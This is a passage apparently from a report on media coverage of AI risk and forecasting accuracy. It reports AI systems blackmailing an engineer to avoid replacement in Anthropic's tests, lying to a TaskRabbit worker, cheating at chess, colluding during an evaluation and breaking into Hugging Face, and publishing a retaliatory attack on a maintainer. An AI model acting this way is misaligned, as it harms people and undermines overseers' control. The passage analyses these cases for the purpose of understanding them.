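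Both errors matter because the episode is evidence about two different abilities. It showed that a model from early 2023 would lie to a stranger without being told to, although the false name in its prompt hinted that concealment was acceptable. It was only weak evidence that the model could devise and carry out a plan alone, since people chose the plan and intervened when it stalled.

### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail

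Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes a group of tests in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, then gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied otherwise.

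Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

The 84% is the chance of blackmail once the model is in that situation, not the chance that a customer's assistant will blackmail somebody. If, hypothetically, one assistant in a million ever encountered such a situation, an 84% rate would mean fewer than one blackmail attempt per million assistants. Similarly, a crash test measures what happens to a car in a collision, not the chance of having one.

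The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, did not mention the test and made it sound as if the threat of removal was enough to cause blackmail. In the experiment, the model also needed a secret to exploit and no better way to avoid removal. The story's first sentence was more careful, reporting that testing had found the system "sometimes willing" to do such things. Fortune (2025) began its story by stating that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", but did not describe the fictional company until the next paragraph. "Often" was accurate only for the model's behaviour in that scenario.

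The following month, Anthropic published a longer study, *Agentic misalignment*, in which researchers ran 16 models from several companies through similar scenarios. In the main blackmail test, they gave each model the goal of promoting American interests and had the fictional company move away from that goal. They also closed off alternatives to blackmail by including emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the board was unreachable, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with the decision.

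Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers added to the prompt, and then in 12% of runs. With 100 runs, the true rate behind a 96% result is probably between about 90% and 98%, but only for that same scenario. A differently worded scenario could produce a very different rate.

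The researchers also ran a control condition, with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, and none of the models misbehaved. This rules out the objection that models threaten people whenever they find a secret in an inbox. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals was enough to cause the behaviour, and instructing the models not to do it often failed to prevent it.

Another headline, quoted by wendywee in *Not a Mastermind*, warned that if you threaten a chatbot, it "will lie, cheat and 'let you die'". "Let you die" refers to a scenario that Anthropic itself called more extreme and more artificial than the others. By using "will", the headline presented what some models did in that scenario as a prediction about chatbots in general.

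*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* addresses the objection that the test scenarios took hundreds of attempts to develop and hardly resemble ordinary use. The best argument for such tests is that developers want to find failures before they affect customers, and may have to look in unlikely places. For reporters, the important point is that a search for failures doesn't measure how common they are.

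Later events weakened two statements that were accurate in 2025. In June of that year, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such behaviour outside tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. Saying that this happens only in laboratories is therefore now an underclaim. The paper's introduction also notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so quoting the 84% or 96% as a fact about today's Claude would be an overclaim.

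### What the ape studies have to do with it

In the July 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement about such results faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. The paper criticises the scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having a weak theoretical basis and exaggerating its findings.

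The paper's main example of an anecdote that was exaggerated as people retold it is the TaskRabbit case. It notes that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which people who cite the episode often omit. It also says that the prompts and transcript are not public and that the researcher may have hinted at lying. However, the Alignment Research Center had withheld only the exact prompts and part of the transcript, and the researcher's one hint in the published part is about who can solve CAPTCHAs.

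Another example is a study of models that cheated at chess by altering the board. One model, OpenAI's o3, tried this in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that they might be meant to confuse the opponent, though they could simply be bad moves.

They also propose a test of how much of the alarm comes from the story around an experiment. Researchers could give a model contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers as often as a model given contradictory instructions about shutting down, confusing instructions, rather than self-preservation, may explain the shutdown result.

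A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed with the call for better controls but said their importance depends on the purpose of the test. Controls are essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave, because anyone can get a high rate by asking for the behaviour. But a single counterexample, however strange the circumstances, is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. The blackmail work was the second kind of test. This is a convincing defence of the experiments, but it also explains why the headlines misled readers, who took a counterexample as evidence of how often models misbehave.

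The reply also rightly objected to the complaint that the blackmail researchers "admit" only in supplementary material that they had closed off the model's other options, since Anthropic says so in the main text of its study.

The disagreement about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The reply was that this comparison supports using words like "goal" and "intend", since the character on stage does have goals, and the helpful assistant that customers deal with is also a character. Readers need to know whether the assistant misbehaves in its usual role, which neither the experiments nor the comparison with actors can show.

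Summerfield and colleagues write that they want more rigorous research because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they do not argue that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future systems. They also recommend that anyone who reports a striking example say how often it happened and under what circumstances, which would have improved most of the headlines above.

### Claude Mythos and a network without defenders

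Claims about AI hacking in 2026 raised the same questions about settings. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to selected organisations.

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. But nobody was defending the network, and the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

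Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and reported that these models could also spot the flaws. This shows that small models can recognise a flaw when pointed to the right place, but not that they could have done the same work as Mythos, which also had to find the place, often in a very large program. Aisle competes for the same customers, so it is another interested source.

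### A test with a real victim

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened while OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, but that is no reassurance, because the agents got into another company's systems.

Headlines differed over who had acted. In their September headlines, ABC News and Kapko held OpenAI responsible for the breach and did not mention agents. Liu's headline about the Senate hearing referred to "Unrestrained AI Agents" and an "OpenAI Hack", which a hurried reader could take to mean that somebody had hacked OpenAI. The security experts cited in Gebru and Bender's essay emphasized the company's negligence.

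METR had already published the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated were communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them rather than stealing the answers.

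These findings support parts of both accounts. As the experts said, it is a sign of poor security that "supposedly isolated" agents could talk to one another. But an account based only on negligence would leave out that hundreds of agents took part in an attack on an outside company. METR's finding about motive also counts against the word "escape", which suggests that the agents wanted to get free. They seem to have wanted to understand the test better, which is still worrying because developers give AI systems scored tasks all the time.

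Legislators and judges need these distinctions. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The agents' motives are part of the evidence for that claim.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November outages

On 28 September Reuters published *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The headline is carefully attributed, making clear that the tests were the company's own and that the Wall Street Journal had the story first. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

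OpenAI is an interested source, but this claim went against its commercial interest. A company seldom says that its own product has failed unless that is true, so the admission is fairly strong evidence. OpenAI may also want to look responsible, but shelving a finished model is an expensive way to do that. "More deception" is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on the earlier model's rate of deception and on whether the tests resembled ordinary work or the blackmail scenario.

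Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press covered the failures under the headline *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). According to the article, the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft had ruled out AI as the cause of its failure.

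The article did describe an indirect connection. Organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence gave this explanation for the agency's outage. "Raising the stakes" is therefore defensible, since it is not a claim that AI caused anything. But people who saw only the headline, a few months after the Hugging Face break-in, could easily have concluded that AI systems were attacking American companies. Adding "no sign of attack" to the headline would have prevented that.

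### Was September's coverage a panic?

In September 2026, several AI executives and researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and many columnists accused the press of panicking.

Some commentators argue that the warnings serve the companies. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. Ball (2026) went further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. But people in the industry also hold most of the evidence. Anthropic disclosed both the blackmail tests and the fact that the scenario was artificial, so a reader who ignored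 industry sources would have learned of neither. Anthropic also released the code for the June study, so others can rerun the tests without relying on its word.

The other argument is that talk of doom distracts from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, named data centres and AI weapons. Whether those harms exist and whether the warnings are right are separate questions. Researchers could use a content analysis to measure whether one subject pushes the other out of the news.

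The most detailed complaint about reporting came from the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. He wrote that the press had spent weeks telling people that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He said the coverage relied on baseless comments by chief executives and on the impressions of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that the New York Times presented Coxon's warning as a "rebellion".

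Bode was right that four months at a company is a weak basis for a claim about the fate of humanity, and that readers learn little about the evidence from a dramatic story about one employee. But Bode's complaint conflated several claims, since someone can think that AI might kill people without thinking that it is conscious. Bode also traced Coxon's warning to a recent spate of hacks by AI agents, so the coverage had some basis in real events. The hacks were good evidence that agents can attack systems in ways their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that extinction was close. A well-calibrated story would have distinguished between those two claims.

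The news site Zeteo published an essay from each side of the dispute. Nate Soares, an AI researcher and author, argued that the threat was real, and the next day Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that it was overblown. Readers got two full arguments instead of two short quotations, but neither essay represented the view that catastrophe is unlikely and still worth preparing for. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that media coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

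### Warnings that got too little weight

Some of the September commentary played down real events. The subheading of Marx's essay put "rogue" and "escaping" in quotation marks and explained stories about such agents as a way to generate press and impress investors. The quotation marks around "escaping" were justified, but the explanation fits the Hugging Face break-in badly, because the victim was another company, METR had published its findings a month earlier, and OpenAI was facing questions from senators of both parties.

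The press also gave more weight to the most dramatic finding in the Claude Opus 4 system card, the blackmail, than to a warning from outside the company. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had examined an early version of the model. It reported more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even internally. Anthropic later wrote that one detail of the system card, the blackmail, had received widespread attention.

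Apollo's tests were artificial too. Most of the prompts told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and one of the invented companies was called "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic thought the results came largely from the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it had since reduced. But it had not rerun Apollo's tests on the version it released, and based its reassurance on similar scenarios of its own. A story about Apollo's warning would have needed to report both that the tests were artificial and that nobody had repeated them on the released model.

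Reporting on the blackmail also made other companies look safer than they were. The May headlines were about Claude, because Anthropic had run the test and published the result. A month later the same behaviour turned up in models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. If only the company that tests for a problem gets the bad headline, its competitors have a reason not to run such tests.

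## How expert predictions about AI have scored

Readers of September's arguments about catastrophe couldn't check who was right, but they could have asked how each speaker's earlier predictions had turned out. Forecasters have published many dated, numerical predictions about AI since 2021, and some can now be scored because their deadlines have passed.

### Scoring a commentator

The usual measure is the *Brier score*. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and average the squared gaps:

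Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards people for stating what they believe. If a commentator thinks an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting. An expert who privately thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true but tells reporters it is 50-50 adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the expected score.

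Calibration takes a table. Suppose that three invented commentators judge the same twenty claims, ten of which come true.

| Commentator | Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0.25 |
| Well informed | 90% | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0.09 |
| | 10% | 10 | 1 (10%) | |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 0.25 |
| | 10% | 10 | 3 (30%) | |

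A commentator can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers tell true claims from false ones, by always giving the probability that matches the share of claims that come true. If three in ten claims come true, for example, the commentator can say 30% every time. When journalists write "too early to tell", they also don't help readers distinguish between claims, and their prediction can't be scored because it contains no number.

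The overconfident commentator gets the same 0.25 but does know something. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = base rate × (1 − base rate) + calibration error − resolution

The base rate is the share of claims that come true. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the commentator's stated probabilities and how often the claims came true, here (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Resolution measures how well the commentator separates likely claims from unlikely ones, here (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. The two cancel in the score. If the commentator had said 70% and 30%, the score would have been 0.21. Readers who know that this commentator is overconfident can adjust the predictions and still learn which claims are more likely, which they can't learn from the cautious commentator.

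### The Olympiad gold medal

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biology, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table adds three benchmarks and treats each result as a yes-or-no question.

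| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |

A forecaster who answered 50% would have scored 0.25 on the Olympiad question, far better than either group. But always answering 50% isn't a good policy. Forecasters who give 2.3% to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. On the other 42 they score almost zero, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50%.

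The four misses in the same direction may amount to little more than one piece of evidence that both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The questions weren't independent, since faster progress in language models would push up all four results. If they had been independent, the joint chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. In the extreme case, where one cause decides all four, the joint chance is as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

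In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. They underestimated the progress of language models. They expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 67%. They slightly overestimated progress on a safety-related skill, making image recognition resist deliberate tampering.

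Experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters but were further off on green technology, so their AI record doesn't show that they forecast better in general. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect faster progress in their own fields, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

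Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups beat educated members of the public but not two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute thinks the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is an argument for reporting a group's view instead of one eminent member's.

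### What the surveys got right about 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people in late 2024 and early 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
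| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

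These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the 2022 groups, though they had the easier task of predicting one year ahead instead of three. They were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that people who tripled the correct figure would still have reached only $19.2 billion.

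The largest benchmark error was on hacking, the skill in the table most directly related to safety. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. In this case, distrust of companies with a stake in the results led forecasters to underestimate hacking ability.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Counted as a "no", its forecast of 40% would have brought the average down to 0.23, slightly better than 50%.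 Because one question can change the result, these scores don't show whether the forecasts were better than 50%. OpenAI also decided the answers, so the forecasters were partly predicting how the company would label its products.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of monthly surveys meant to track what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts who answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

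OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 51 weeks after the survey closed. On an ordinary reading of the question, the three forecasts score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. All three concern the same event, so they don't count as three separate successes or failures.

Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Doubters tended to ignore or dismiss company statements, and one cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said that June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Some doubters had also allowed for the institute's two-year wait before awarding the prize. OpenAI was the first to solve one of the problems, twenty months after Hassabis spoke. Hassabis had the wrong company and was a little early, but he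 was a much better guide than the institute's president, despite having a commercial interest that the president lacked.

An AI system nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast before the spring 2026 survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected the best AI system at the end of the year to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The panel's forecasts about adoption have later deadlines. Experts predicted, for instance, that AI would use 4% of American electricity in 2027 and that about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would involve AI by 2030. The institute doesn't seem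 to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet.

### Programmers who felt faster

Most of these forecasts were about how AI would perform on tests. The clearest study of its effect on people's work is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial run by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered cash for accuracy.

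| Who estimated | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The programmers, in advance | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers were good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the real times at about 0.6, with or without AI. They were wrong only about the effect of AI, and working with it for weeks barely changed their minds. Experts who use a tool every day can therefore still misjudge how much it helps.

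The margin of error ranged from 2% to 39% more time, so the tools probably slowed these people down, though perhaps only slightly. Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to newer tools, smaller projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning group took 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new group 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall gain at 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the work. But many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, so the experiment probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thinks the true gain is likely to be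 larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. Commentators who still quote the original study's 19% slowdown as a fact about AI coding tools are understating how much the tools help.

Surveys produce much higher estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people use AI to do quick jobs that weren't worth doing before. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

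Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, while experts and programmers overestimated how much time AI tools would save. A product can earn more than expected and still save less time than expected, because people will pay for a tool that makes work easier or that they expect to improve.

### People who grade their own predictions

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher now at METR, registered predictions for 2025 in the AI Digest survey and scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's predictions were somewhat too optimistic for most benchmarks, but the revenue prediction of about $17 billion was far too low.

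Cotra's best guess in January was that the longest software task an AI system could complete half the time in 2026 would take a person 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed more than 100 hours by December. On 20 November, METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. METR used new, harder tasks and warns that such abilities are getting difficult to measure, but so far the January forecast looks more accurate than the revised one.

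Cotra listed five things that AI probably would be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, with roughly 80% confidence in each. Cotra expected that AI wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but AI systems could clearly do this by October. That is one failure among the ten predictions, and a well-calibrated forecaster should expect about two.

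*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, also made many checkable predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, averaged across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but the project prefers the category average because almost half the predictions concerned computing power. The forecast of coding ability was on schedule according to the originally published graph, which contained an error, and a third too fast according to a corrected version.

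Predictions in words leave the grader more freedom than numerical ones. *AI 2027* had predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as only a potential counterexample, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users provoked, and users had partly provoked Grok. A critic would probably have marked the prediction wrong.

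The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its predictions as hits, partial hits or misses. It had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and it counted a hit when the model Kimi K3 led one ranking for web development, though it noted that this wasn't overall supremacy. A separate page, State of AI Report's *Predictions*, includes under "The Calls We Got Right" a prediction about opposition to data centres that the report had graded as partial. The predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The page of successes also doesn't show how many predictions failed.

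Sceptics' lists have the same weakness. In March 2024 Gary Marcus predicted that the year would bring either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and that companies' lasting use of AI would be "modest". There was no GPT-5 that year, so the first prediction was right. But it would also have counted as right if GPT-5 had come out and Marcus had found it disappointing, and "modest" could describe almost any result.

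### Which questions get asked

Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested AI models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that the best ones seemed to beat the human crowd but not a group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that the gap had closed on its own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results come from a single round in 2024, so the test compares AI systems with human results that have not been updated since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound.

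Questions with short deadlines also get scored first. When Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, only 69 of 111 questions had clear answers. In the 2022 tournament only 38 of 172 did, and the questions about human extinction will stay open for decades. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about those long-run dangers. The Olympiad result is therefore no reason to trust people who think AI will probably kill everyone, nor is the forecasters' generally good record on rare events a reason to trust those who think it won't.

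Wording can distort the answers too. One panel question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked respondents to predict how their fellow panellists would vote on which description fitted best. The institute reported these predicted vote shares as the probability of each scenario, but a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the "slow" scenario assumed household robots sooner than an optimistic Wall Street forecast did, so respondents who expected slower progress had no option that matched their view. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reworded its report after readers pointed out the probability error.

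## How readers respond to hedges, expert disagreement and corrections

Careful wording helps only if readers notice it and interpret it correctly. Surveys measure what people believe about AI and how much they trust the news. To learn how a hedge or a quotation affects readers, researchers run experiments in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of the same text.

### What the public and the experts believe

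The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and about 1,000 AI experts around the same time. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public (51%) but only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI. Concern had not eased by June 2025, when Pew surveyed another 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). About half thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships.

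These answers don't show that the public underestimates AI, since someone can dislike a technology because they think it is powerful. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more likely and more serious than experts did. Pew also recruited its experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences, many of whom have a stake in the technology's success.

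In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published before ChatGPT, scholars from several disciplines said that the best-known stories about AI came from science fiction and kept people from understanding what the technology could do at the time. They criticised films and novels at least as much as newspapers. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of the reporters who cover AI.

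Trust in news generally is low, at 37% across 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The figure comes from the Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report, which is based on almost 100,000 people. Trust had fallen in 29 of the markets.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the same survey that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Among active users, 44% trust what they get, and only 4% regularly click through to the original source. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an OpenAI announcement is reading a summary written by OpenAI's own product and will rarely see the evidence.

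The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers only six countries. Weekly use of AI for news there had doubled from 3% to 6%, and people expected AI to make news cheaper and faster but less trustworthy. None of these surveys shows whom people would believe about a particular claim, such as a company's statement that its model can hack a bank.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

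Journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them or their sources look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In one experiment, people read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Others saw a sentence saying the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 without a hedge, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

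*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, run with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. The range this time was wide, from 10% to 34%.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. An effect of −0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw no hedge trusted the number more than the average reader of the hedged version did.

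| Effect of adding | Study | Seeing the number as uncertain | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | van der Bles and colleagues | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| | Kerr and colleagues | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| A sentence saying that the number is uncertain | van der Bles and colleagues | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| | Kerr and colleagues | +0.28 | −0.19 | −0.09 |

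Readers who first learn that a number, such as an unemployment figure, is subject to error should trust it a little less. Reporters fear that readers will also lose trust in the source, but ranges caused almost no such loss. Hedging did not raise trust in the number or its source in either Covid-19 experiment.

Readers noticed that a number was uncertain, but hardly noticed how uncertain it was. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and in another version changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change significantly affected how uncertain people thought the number was. In a second pandemic experiment, British readers who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with its range, from 371 to 1,081, rated it as no more uncertain than those who saw 591 alone.

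Adding a single word such as "estimated" or "around" to a figure did not change readers' impressions. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real story. The unemployment rate seemed slightly more uncertain to them when it was given with a range (3.7% to 4.1%) than without one, and their trust did not change. The wording "an estimated 3.9%" had no clear effect on perceived uncertainty or trust.

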